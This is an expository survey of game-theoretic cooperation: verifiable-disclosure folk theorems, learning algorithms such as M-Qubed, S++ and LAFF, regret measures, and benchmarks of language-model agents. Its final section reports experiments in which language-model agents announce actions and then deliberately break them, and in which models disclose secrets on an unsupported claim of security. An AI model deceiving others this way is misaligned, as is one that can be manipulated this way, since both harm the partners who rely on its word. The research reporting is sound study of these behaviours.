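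The result requires strong assumptions. Players must be able to prove their private information in a way that cannot be faked. Their devices must bind them and respond to one another. They also need a shared source of random numbers that they all trust, and the same initial beliefs about how likely each kind of player is.

DiGiovanni and Clifton then prove a folk theorem: the players can sustain any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, in which each player expects at least as much as they could get if the others punished them as harshly as possible while disclosing nothing to them. Players no longer need a reward for honesty, because they act on what others have proved and false claims have no effect.

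In the honey example, both devices could disclose the two values and sell at the midpoint whenever *b* is higher. Alice and Bob would then capture the full 1/6 instead of 9/64. With any other partner, the device discloses nothing and refuses to trade, so neither side gains. The agent is therefore cooperative with copies of itself, secure, and unrewarding to bullies. The 16% loss comes entirely from information that the traders can't prove or safely disclose.

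As with the earlier folk theorems, other equilibria exist, such as never trading or trading at very uneven prices, so the players may still disagree about terms.

### Building such a device

Like CliqueBot, the device described above cooperates only with exact copies of itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt ε-grounded FairBot so that it checks whether its partner discloses its information and follows the plan. The adapted program still cooperates without checking with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.01, a partner can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program.

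Private information creates another problem for programs that read each other's code, because the code may contain that information. One remedy is to store the information separately from the strategy. Another is to put copies of both agents in a sealed computing environment where they can read everything but can't act on the outside world. If a copy tries to send out information that the other side has refused to disclose, the environment deletes everything inside it.

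Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply a similar approach to inventors, who can't sell an idea without describing it and can't take it back afterwards. Suppose an idea is worth 1 with an investor's help and 0.4 without it. An investor who hears the idea could use it without paying, so the inventor says nothing and gets 0.4. If two AI agents negotiate inside secure hardware that erases everything when they fail to agree, the inventor can safely disclose the idea. Splitting the extra 0.6 equally gives the inventor 0.7 and the investor 0.3. If the idea is very valuable, the companies that run the hardware might profit by stealing it, so the inventor should disclose only part of it.

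The agents must also recognise when disclosure is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models answer an investor's questions about an invention, and scored how much they disclosed from 0 to 1:

| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
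| It is secure, but the check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, which is sensible. But an unsupported claim of security raised average disclosure almost as much as a claim backed by a successful check, so a dishonest partner could obtain secrets just by making the claim. Three models disclosed less when the check succeeded than when they had only the claim.

### When nobody can prove anything

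Many values are impossible to verify. Bob may want the honey because it reminds him of home, and no document can show how much that is worth to him. Even if his program contains a number for the honey's value, he may have entered a low one to get a better price.

Binding commitments alone don't solve this problem. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) lets players make commitments that depend on one another, but not prove their private information. They can then sustain only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying about that information. For Alice and Bob, the limit of 9/64 therefore applies again.

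Traders who deal with each other repeatedly can do better by limiting how often each may make a given claim. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) links many decisions and requires each person's reports to match the known distribution of values. Over 100 jars of honey, for instance, Bob would have to report a value below 0.1 ten times, a value between 0.1 and 0.2 ten times, and so on. He can't claim to have little interest in every jar, so he does best to save his low reports for the jars he wants least. As the number of decisions grows, the loss per decision becomes negligible. *A note on linked bargaining* (Cohn, 2010) shows that in two-person bargaining this loss can shrink exponentially.

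This method works only if the values vary independently from one decision to the next and both sides know the distribution. Escobar and Toikka relax the independence requirement in *A Folk Theorem with Markovian Private Information*, showing that patient players who communicate can get close to efficiency even if today's value influences tomorrow's. But if Bob's value never changes, a quota on his reports forces him to lie about most jars, and Alice learns nothing about his value.

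## Learning algorithms with guarantees against both kinds of partner

Quotas and disclosure devices help only traders who have agreed to use them. An agent often has no such agreement with an unfamiliar partner. The partner might retaliate, forgive, hold out for a larger share or cooperate no matter what the agent does, and the agent can only find out by playing.

Tit-for-tat responds to every partner by the same fixed rule. A learning algorithm estimates how its partner behaves and looks for a good reply, which can earn it more than tit-for-tat would. But it has to experiment to learn, and the partner may react badly to the experiments.

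### When a test does lasting damage

Suppose the agent's partner has cooperated in every round so far. It may be an unconditional cooperator, or it may be playing grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection. The two look identical until the agent defects. As Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, point out, no learning algorithm can do as well as possible against both. With the usual payoffs, the long-run averages are:

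| Agent's policy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Never defect | 3 | 3 |
| Defect once to test, then best-respond | 5 | 1 |
| Best possible for an agent that knows its partner | 5 | 3 |

Each policy falls 2 short against one of the partners. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to test falls 1 short on average against each partner, and no algorithm has a smaller worst-case shortfall.

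An agent that doesn't want to exploit unconditional cooperators can settle for the first row, so this result mainly limits agents that do. But cooperative agents face a similar problem. A partner might be defecting now and return to cooperation with a probability of only 1% each time the agent cooperates. To tell this partner from a permanent defector, the agent must cooperate about 100 times while the partner defects, giving up a point each time. Powers and Shoham use a partner of this kind to show that learning can take arbitrarily long unless the partner plays every action with some minimum probability.

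### Three criteria for a learning algorithm

In their earlier paper, Powers and Shoham proposed three criteria that an algorithm should meet with high probability after a reasonably short learning period. The first section described two of them. Compatibility means that the algorithm does well against copies of itself, and safety means that it earns nearly the security value against anyone. The third, targeted optimality, means that against any partner in a chosen class, it earns nearly as much as the best response to that partner would.

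Powers and Shoham's first algorithm, MetaStrategy, targeted only the class of stationary partners, whose chance of taking each action never changes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to every stationary partner is to defect, so this class excludes every partner that would reward cooperation. The later paper widens the class to include partners whose actions depend on the last *k* rounds, such as tit-for-tat.

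Grim trigger would make targeted optimality impossible, so the partners in the class must either respond only to the agent's moves or have some chance of playing every action after every history. Under either condition, no early mistake is permanent. None of the three criteria depends on what the partner earns, so an algorithm can meet them all and still reward bullies.

### Manipulator

Powers and Shoham's algorithm for this wider class, Manipulator, starts by trying to lead its partner with a strategy called Godfather. Godfather picks an outcome that gives both players more than their security values and plays its own part. If the partner departs from that outcome, Godfather holds the partner to its security value until the partner returns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with mutual cooperation as the target, this is tit-for-tat. Manipulator uses a randomised version to also collect data on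 how the partner reacts to different histories.

The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It makes the offer for a set number of rounds.
2. In a second trial phase, if its average has fallen short of what the offer should earn, it sometimes switches to the best response to what it has observed.
3. At the end of the trial, it checks whether the partner's moves fit a strategy with a memory of *k* rounds. If so, it adopts the best response to that strategy. If not, but the offer has worked, it keeps making the offer. Otherwise it falls back on a default best response.
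4. For the rest of the game, it monitors its average payoff. If this drops too far below the security value, it plays the strategy that guarantees the security value.

Manipulator finds the best response by counting how often the partner takes each action after each history of length *k*, then searching for the most profitable cycle of its own actions. Powers and Shoham prove that it meets all three criteria, but the trial must be long. With two actions, the required length is proportional to 2ᵏ, so it doubles with each extra round of memory. For partners that also respond to their own moves, the required length also increases as their rarest action becomes rarer.

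In the paper's experiments, Manipulator and its rivals played 22 kinds of game for 200,000 rounds per match. Manipulator scored best in nearly every game and earned more with a copy of itself than any other algorithm did with its own copy. Only Godfather did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it never experimented, which gave its partners a clearer signal, and because it waited longer for them to adapt. This inflexibility hurt it in games where it needed to adapt to its partner.

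*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) lists a later extension of Manipulator to more than two players. The original algorithm has an obvious weakness in Chicken. A partner that always dares is easy to model, so Manipulator correctly computes that its own best response is to yield.

### M-Qubed

Manipulator requires its partner's payoffs to design an offer. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes M-Qubed, an algorithm that uses only its own payoffs and both players' moves. M-Qubed combines three tendencies.

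M-Qubed is based on reinforcement learning. For each combination of recent history and action, it estimates the total future payoff, giving later rounds less weight, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Because the history includes the last moves, the estimates can reflect that defecting now leads to worse rounds later.

The second tendency is optimism. M-Qubed starts every estimate at the highest value the game could produce. Whatever it tries first earns less than that, so the estimate for that choice falls below the estimates for untried ones, and M-Qubed tries something else. The estimates keep falling until some pattern of play earns as much as the best remaining estimate. Two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore get past mutual defection, which earns too little to stop the search, and reach mutual cooperation. When Crandall and Goodrich removed the optimism,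 M-Qubed did worse with copies of itself than any other version they tested.

Caution is the third. M-Qubed tracks how far its total payoff has fallen behind its security value, and has a fixed limit on this loss. The probability that it follows its cautious rule is

(loss so far ÷ limit)¹⁰

This is about 0.1% when the loss reaches half the limit and 35% when it reaches nine tenths. If the loss ever reaches the full limit, M-Qubed permanently switches to its security strategy. Its expected total loss is therefore bounded however hostile the partner is, and its average loss per round approaches zero.

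Crandall and Goodrich entered M-Qubed in tournaments with 16 other learning algorithms. Each pair played 12 games for 300,000 rounds. M-Qubed had the highest average score, 0.616 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest share of the population in evolutionary contests. It also came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its average there was only 0.301, closer to the 0.2 each player gets from mutual defection than to the 0.6 from mutual cooperation.

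M-Qubed did worst in games where a player profits by insisting on its favourite outcome. It came tenth and eleventh in two games where the players wanted to coordinate but disagreed about how. The winners of those games mostly repeated the action that could give them their highest payoff.

### S++ and why it yields

M-Qubed needs thousands of rounds to learn from scratch. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) speeds up learning by giving the algorithm ready-made strategies, called experts, to choose from. Some experts are leaders, which propose an outcome and punish a partner that gains by departing from it. Others are followers, which go along with a partner's proposal, best-respond to its observed behaviour or maximise the payoff they can guarantee themselves. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the method generates four leaders and eight followers.

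Crandall's S++ keeps an aspiration level and considers only experts that could plausibly earn that much, because trying every expert in turn would be slow and the partner would see only incoherent behaviour. The level starts at the highest potential payoff of any expert, and each round it moves 1% of the way towards what the algorithm actually earns. Experts with lower potential payoffs become available only after those with higher ones have failed. If S++'s overall earnings fall too far below its security value, it plays for security instead.

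The method worked well by a measure Crandall calls disappointment. This is the gap between what an algorithm earned and what it would have earned by following its best expert from the start, given how the partner would have reacted. Crandall used the method to improve four existing algorithms and tested them in ten games against 12 kinds of partner. After 1,000 rounds, the average disappointment of all four was below 0.05, on a payoff scale of 0 to 1.

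The falling aspiration level also makes S++ give in to bullies. In Chicken, suppose S++ starts by aiming for 0.625, the payoff from taking turns, and its partner always dares. If S++ dares in return, it gets 0 and its aspiration falls by 1% per round. After 92 rounds the level is below 0.25, so the expert that best-responds by yielding becomes available. Yielding earns more than anything else S++ has tried, so it keeps yielding. The partner gets nothing for 92 rounds and 1 in every later round, so in a game of more than about 245 rounds it earns more than it would have by taking turns.

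Crandall's measure penalizes the initial resistance. One of his improved algorithms did worse than its original version during the first 100 rounds against a bully because its aspiration level took time to fall. Giving in sooner does earn more against a partner that will never yield. But it would also give a partner that is still choosing its strategy even more reason to become a bully.

*Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that both M-Qubed and S++ lack substantial theoretical analysis. Both have proofs of safety, but the evidence that they can cooperate comes mainly from experiments.

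### Why low regret is not enough

Researchers who want stronger guarantees often look to regret. In its standard form, regret compares an algorithm's total payoff with that of the best single action, keeping the partner's moves as they were:

regret = (best fixed action's total against the partner's actual moves) − (algorithm's total)

An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below, whatever the partner does. Many algorithms achieve this, and all of them are secure in the long run, because some fixed action would always have earned at least the security value on average against the moves the partner actually made.

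But this guarantee rules out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each time an agent cooperates, it earns at least 1 less than it would have by defecting against the same move. If it cooperates in a fixed share of rounds, however small, its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A no-regret algorithm must therefore defect almost all the time, even against tit-for-tat. Crandall illustrates the problem with 20 rounds against tit-for-tat. With the payoffs used here, always cooperating earns an average of 3 per round, with an average regret of 2. Always defecting earns only 1.2 per round but has no regret. Regret is calculated as if tit-for-tat would have made the same moves whatever the agent did, but after the first round tit-for-tat cooperates only if the agent cooperated in the previous round.

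In Chicken, yielding is the best reply to a partner that always dares, so any no-regret algorithm must end up yielding to that partner almost every time. The partner's average payoff is then close to 1. To exploit the agent this way, the partner only needs to know that the agent's algorithm has no regret.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that, in most games, a player facing a no-regret learner can get roughly what it would get by committing to a strategy in advance and letting the learner respond. If the learner has more than two actions and uses a common method that favours whichever action has done best so far, the player can get even more by building up a misleading history and then changing its behaviour before the learner adjusts.

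Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, identify which pairs of average payoffs two agents can reach when each must meet its own regret requirement, which may be stricter for one agent than for the other. They prove that for each of these outcomes, some pair of algorithms can reach it while keeping their regret guarantees against all other partners. A regret guarantee can thus be compatible with many divisions of the gains, so we can infer little from it alone about whether the division is fair.

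### An algorithm that learns but won't be bullied

DiGiovanni and Tewari aim to combine learning with a guarantee about the partner's incentives in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*. Their algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), switches between leading and following, like S++, but also tests whether its partner is exploiting it. Both players know the payoffs and share a public random signal, which lets them take turns by tossing a coin.

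LAFF's standard of fairness is the egalitarian bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. LAFF can insist on an outcome only if it can make departing from it unprofitable. Suppose it can remember and punish for *K* rounds. The outcome is enforceable if

*K* × (partner's fair payoff − partner's security value) > partner's largest gain from departing

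In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner gets 2 more per round from mutual cooperation than its security value, and a single defection gains it an extra 2. One round of punishment only cancels that gain, so LAFF needs a memory of at least two rounds.

LAFF has a different goal for each of three classes of partner:

| Class | Behaviour | What LAFF aims to earn |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on the last *K* rounds | The best possible payoff against that rule |
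| Follower | Learns the best response to LAFF once LAFF's behaviour settles | The fair payoff if the partner insists on fairness, or the most LAFF can enforce if it accepts anything |
| Adversarial | Anything else | The security value |

These goals do not apply to exploitative partners. They cover a partner with bounded memory only if it allows LAFF to earn at least its fair payoff, and an adversarial partner only if that partner earns less than its own fair payoff when LAFF plays for security.

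#### The four experts

LAFF has two leaders and two followers:

- The *Bully Leader* demands the outcome that is best for LAFF among those it can enforce.
- The *Egalitarian Leader* demands the fair outcome. It punishes departures only for as long as necessary to make them unprofitable.
- The *Conditional Follower* uses reinforcement learning to find a best response, but regularly checks its results. If its average is below the fair payoff by more than slow learning could explain, it starts playing as the Egalitarian Leader.
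- The *Conditional Maximin* expert plays for security, but checks what the partner earns. If the partner is getting more than its fair payoff, this expert also switches to the Egalitarian Leader, for the rest of the game.

The allowance for slow learning comes from a known bound on the learning method. After *τ* rounds, let *L*(*τ*) be the most that the method should have lost, in total, compared with the best response. The Conditional Follower switches when

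average payoff < fair payoff − *L*(*τ*)/*τ*

The allowance *L*(*τ*)/*τ* shrinks as the game goes on. A low average early on could just mean that LAFF hasn't yet found the best response, but later it means that there is no good response to the partner's rule.

LAFF tries the experts in order of how much they might earn. It starts with the Conditional Follower and then the Bully Leader, with its best enforceable payoff as the target for both. It then tries the Conditional Follower again and the Egalitarian Leader, with the fair payoff as the target, followed by the Conditional Follower a third time, with the security value as the target, and finally Conditional Maximin. LAFF moves to the next expert when the current one's average payoff falls short of its target by more than a shrinking margin of error. The Conditional Follower is repeated because the best response to a fixed partner may earn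 anything from the security value to more than the Bully Leader could.

#### LAFF against a bully in Chicken

In Chicken, LAFF's best enforceable payoff is 1, from daring while the partner yields. The fair payoff is 0.625 and the security value 0.25. Against a partner that always dares, the experts do as follows:

| Expert | What it does | LAFF averages | Partner averages | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
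| Conditional Follower | Learns to yield | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| | After the test, dares half the time | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bully Leader | Always dares | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Follower | Dares half the time | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Egalitarian Leader | Dares half the time | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Conditional Follower | Dares half the time | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Conditional Maximin | Yields | 0.25 | 1 | None |
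| | After the test, dares half the time | 0.125 | 0.5 | None |

The Egalitarian Leader tosses a public coin, dares on heads and yields on tails. It needs no separate punishment in this game, because a partner that also dares on heads gets 0 instead of 0.25. Once the Conditional Follower has detected exploitation, it plays the same way whenever its turn comes again.

The bully gets 1 per round only while LAFF is learning to yield and briefly at the final stage. In the long run the bully averages 0.5, less than the 0.625 it would have earned by taking turns. LAFF averages 0.125, half its security value. Any agent that refuses to reward a bully in Chicken has to accept this loss, and LAFF does so only after finding evidence of bullying.

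If the partner copies LAFF's last action, LAFF can earn at least the fair payoff, so it learns the best response without triggering the test. Although LAFF resists being bullied, it bullies a partner that always best-responds to its past behaviour. It dares every time and gets 1 to the partner's 0.25.

#### What DiGiovanni and Tewari prove

The main theorem has two parts. First, with high probability, LAFF's total shortfall from its goal after *T* rounds, for every partner in the three classes apart from the exceptions, grows no faster than

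(*SA* log *T*)^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3)

Here *A* is the number of actions and *S* is the number of situations that LAFF distinguishes. The average shortfall per round is roughly proportional to one over the cube root of *T*, so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds. *S* can be large because LAFF distinguishes situations by recent actions and coin tosses. In a game where each player has two actions, *S* is 64 when *K* is 1 and 16,384 when *K* is 3.

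The second part is the guarantee against exploitation. A partner counts as exploitative if it follows a fixed rule, LAFF would earn clearly less than its fair payoff even with the best response to that rule, and the partner would earn more than its own fair payoff if LAFF played for security. If LAFF can enforce the fair outcome, then with high probability such a partner's long-run average payoff does not exceed its fair payoff. DiGiovanni and Tewari do not prove this for partners that adapt their demands as they go.

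The second part requires the exceptions to the first. LAFF can't guarantee its security value against every partner, because a bully in Chicken could use that guarantee to extract 1 per round. The two parts don't conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a permanent defector earns only 1 if LAFF also defects, well below the fair 3. LAFF can therefore defect and get its security value.

A simpler algorithm could always enforce the egalitarian solution, starting from the first round. DiGiovanni and Tewari agree that it would be unexploitable in their sense, but it would miss chances to earn more from other partners. How much that matters depends on where the extra earnings come from. Some partners offer other reasonable terms, which LAFF can learn to accept. Others cooperate unconditionally, and LAFF learns to defect against them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, getting 5 to their 0. Both count as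 successes in the proof, although an agent that aims to be cooperative should want only the first. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) takes the simpler approach and focuses on an algorithm that reaches the egalitarian solution with copies of itself.

#### Tests in 11 games

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 games against seven other algorithms, with 200,000 rounds per match. In most games, its shortfall eventually stopped growing. In three games, it kept growing against a simple learner and against a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, perhaps because the switching rules depend on quantities that LAFF can't observe. The researchers had to set the margins by hand, using four other games.

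The most informative comparison is between what a partner earns by bullying an algorithm and what it would earn as a copy of that algorithm. The figures are averages over all 11 games, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and the partner in the first player's position:

| Algorithm | Partner earns by bullying | Partner earns as a copy | Algorithm earns against the bully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learner | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
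| S++ | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| M-Qubed | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Manipulator | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LAFF | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Of the five algorithms in the table, only LAFF makes bullying unprofitable. It earns about 0.12 less against the bully than the other four do, but a partner that knows how LAFF responds has no reason to be a bully. The forgiving version of tit-for-tat, a fixed rule that doesn't learn, also made bullying unprofitable. The bully averaged 0.72 against it, while a copy of it averaged 0.80. None of the eight algorithms did better against LAFF than a copy of LAFF, so if two people each had to choose one of the eight, both choosing LAFF would be an equilibrium.

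In another equilibrium, one person chooses the bully and the other the basic learner. If both choose the bully, they average less than 0.5. DiGiovanni and Tewari think people would find it easier to agree on LAFF, since neither has to accept the worse role. They also simulated a population where more successful algorithms spread, and on average LAFF took over completely. They measured an algorithm's success by its score in whichever of the two positions it did worse in, which favours algorithms that treat their copies fairly.

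LAFF is also stricter than it needs to be. It punishes partners that hold it below the fair payoff even if they do badly themselves, although nobody has a reason to adopt a strategy that hurts both sides. Its fixed standard of fairness may also lead it to punish partners that sincerely follow a different one, a problem Stastny and colleagues found in their trained agents.

### Partners that nobody can learn in time

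LAFF's proof leaves out grim trigger for the reason given earlier, and other adaptive partners can be much harder to deal with. Crandall adapts an example in which a partner cooperates for the first 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent's moves in those rounds exactly match a secret sequence, the partner cooperates forever, and otherwise it defects forever. An agent that knew the sequence could then defect and get 5 in every later round. An agent that doesn't know it can't learn anything about the partner until it is too late to use, so it has to guess. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1 in 10³⁰), so it can't count on more than its security value of 1.

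The agent in this example misses only a chance to exploit somebody, but learning can fail in the same way when the agent only wants to cooperate. Suppose two traders earn money only if they take their goods to the same market, north or south. One possible partner goes north every week, but stays home for good if the agent ever goes south. Another goes south every week, but stays home for good if the agent ever goes north. Each would cooperate forever with an agent that kept going to the right market. In the first week the agent can't tell which partner it has, and a wrong guess ends the partnership. Whatever strategy it uses, it has at least a 50% chance of guessing wrong and earning nothing with at least one of the two partners.

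Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove more generally that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner, even when, for each partner, there is some fixed strategy it is certain to cooperate with. The agent lacks information about its partner at the only moment when it could use it. This problem can arise even when neither partner is a threat to the agent, so it is not a conflict between cooperating and staying safe.

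But these partners are rather odd, because a trader who stays at home forever because of one wrong turn also gives up its own profits. Loftin and Oliehoek discuss assuming that partners adapt rationally, instead of requiring an agent to cooperate with every possible partner. Designers can also avoid the problem by agreeing on a convention beforehand, or by letting the agents talk before the first move.

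### Regret that allows for the partner's reactions

In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) try to keep as much as possible of the regret approach for partners that react. They define repeated policy regret as how much more the agent could have earned with the best alternative strategy, given how the partner's strategy would have responded to it. This is close to Crandall's disappointment, but the alternatives are not limited to a list of experts and may change over time.

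The two definitions give different results when two tit-for-tat players meet and cooperate throughout, averaging 3 per round. Standard regret assumes the partner would have cooperated regardless, so each player could have earned 5 by defecting and has a regret of 2 per round. The new definition accounts for the retaliation that early defection would have provoked. The best alternative is then to cooperate until the last round and defect, which gains 2 only once. Average regret therefore approaches zero as the game gets longer, and an algorithm can cooperate and still satisfy the criterion.

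One similar, earlier definition compares the agent only with strategies that repeat a single action. Another allows any strategy but needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the game. Liu and colleagues allow more alternatives and more responsive partners while aiming to keep the computation manageable.

Liu and colleagues can't escape the impossibility results altogether. Without restrictions on memory, their measure coincides with the one Loftin and Oliehoek used, and in the worst case the regret per round never shrinks. Liu and colleagues therefore require players to behave similarly after similar histories, and limit how much the alternative strategy may change from round to round. These conditions exclude Crandall's partner with the secret sequence, because a single different move in round 50 would reverse its behaviour in round 10,000.

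Liu and colleagues give three algorithms that work under further conditions. The first relies on a separate procedure that can solve hard optimisation problems, the second minimises a simplified version of the regret, and the third minimises the regret directly when partners change their strategies slowly. If every player uses such algorithms, the players can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game in which all threats are credible. In experiments with games such as the Stag Hunt, minimising the new kind of regret led to more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs.

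The new measure removes standard regret's bias against cooperation, but it still favours giving in to bullies. A partner that always dares in Chicken does not react to anything, so the best alternative is to yield every time and collect 0.25. Because LAFF refuses to give in, its regret is 0.125 per round for as long as the game lasts. A better algorithm could reduce this regret, but could not eliminate it while keeping the bully at or below the fair payoff of 0.625. As the first section showed, an agent that does this can earn at most 0.156, so its regret is at least 0.094 per round.

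## Language-model agents, as tested and as trained

A language model can play any of these games without a purpose-built algorithm, because it can read the rules in ordinary language. Researchers can therefore put the same agents into one game under different rules and compare the results. They can also train the models further, and the training method strongly affects how the models treat their partners.

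### The same models under different rules

The benchmark *CoopEval* covers four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

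The models played each game once with no remedy and then under four remedies. With repetition, there was an 80% chance of another round with the same partner. With reputation, the models changed partners every round but could see records. The other two remedies were mediators and payment contracts, which the models proposed and voted on.

To combine the games, the researchers rescaled payoffs so that players earn 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. In all four games, 0 is also the security value. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

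| Remedy | Average for all six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Record of the partner's own recent rounds | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Record that also covers earlier partners' histories | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Theory gives little reason to expect such large differences. *CoopEval* proves that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each remedy has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this result also requires a high enough chance of another round, and 80% is ample in all four games. For the shorter record, the proof gives a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which threats need not be credible. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium under every remedy.

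Without a remedy, the newer models almost always defected, but GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and averaged −0.132, below its security value. Some models also did badly when a remedy was available. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating to the mediator was its best choice, but then picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". With contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.557.

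Selection removed most of these losses by making the weaker models rare. The figures near 1 therefore apply to populations of models that do well together. The first column is a better guide for an agent that may meet any of the six models.

### Why a fuller record did not help

In theory, a record that also covers earlier partners' histories should help, because it can show whether a defection was a justified punishment. In *CoopEval*, however, the fuller record did slightly worse. The difference between 0.227 and 0.321 is weak evidence by itself, because it is small compared with the reported margins of about 0.10 and 0.14. But when the researchers varied the length of the records in the Prisoner's Dilemma, shorter ones also tended to produce more cooperation.

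The models seemed to have trouble interpreting the records. They mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their explanations under reputation, far more often than under any other remedy. They defected against 80–100% of partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, which gave partners little reason to earn a good one.

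Tewolde, who led the study, suggests that remedies differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract changes the payoffs directly, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a record, the agent must judge its partner from a history and work out how future partners will judge its own response. The models also had no way to agree on a norm for these judgements. Tewolde therefore treats the ranking as a comparison of particular designs, and a reputation system with an explicit norm might do much better.

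Even accurate records therefore help only an agent that can tell from them which partners are willing to cooperate.

### Slow to retaliate, or quick to defect

Repeated games require less interpretation, but models can still respond badly to the moves they observe. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models in 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with the payoffs used here. Two were instruction-tuned models, trained mainly to follow requests, and three were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Each model played 50 games against each of four zero-determinant strategies, two extortionate and two generous.

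| Difference in cooperation rate, in percentage points | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| With generous partners, compared with extortionate ones | −3 | +29 |
| After mutual cooperation, compared with after being the sole cooperator | −7 | +49 |

The instruction-tuned models hardly distinguished between the two kinds of partner. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, cooperated 28 percentage points more often after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. A partner can keep exploiting such an agent even though the agent sees every move.

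Against extortioners, the reasoning models often ended up near mutual defection, with each player getting about 1 point per round. Tit-for-tat gets the same result against an extortioner, and that result denies the extortioner any reward for extortion, though Jung and colleagues regard it as a failure to coordinate. The reasoning models also defected against generous partners, which is the more serious problem.

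The written reasoning of one of them, Qwen3-8B, shows how this happened. The model estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate, compared the expected payoffs for that round alone, and chose to defect. It ignored how the partner would respond in later rounds.

Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, reminding the model that the best immediate payoff may not lead to the highest total. This widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous and extortionate partners from 53 to 80 points, but did not help Llama. Evidently, Qwen3-8B could reciprocate but often failed to consider later rounds, while Llama had a different problem. All five models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger models may not share these faults.

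### Announcements that models interpret differently

Agents can also tell each other what they intend to do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games, with groups of five playing for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose its action. It then saw what everyone had announced and done, and rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They ran each of the 126 combinations of game and group 20 times.

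No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 deviated from 96.7% of its announcements in one game and 15.3% in another. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where models broke their word most often, over 90% of the deviations were already in their private plans. But these plans are also generated text and may not show what determined the choice.

A false announcement does not always hurt anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal that the others help pay for. They earn 3 each if all order cheap meals and 2 each if all order expensive ones. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones, and averaged 2.99. Groups of GPT agents announced cheap meals, then ordered expensive ones, and averaged 2.00.

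Mixed groups had a more serious problem. A player who always orders the expensive meal is guaranteed at least 2, but a lone Llama agent earned far less:

| Four other players | Llama announces | Llama earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | First | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First | 0.02 | 2.62 |

Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced that they would do so. The others ordered expensive meals whatever Llama announced. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, although Llama could see every broken promise. When Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else, it earned even less (0.23 with the GPT agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents) because it acted on their misleading announcements.

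When a Claude agent joined four GPT agents, none of them exploited the others. At first they promised to order cheap meals and then ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they announced the expensive meals honestly, and their average trust rating had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0. They still earned only 2.00 each, so the ratings measured how predictable the other agents were, not whether they cooperated.

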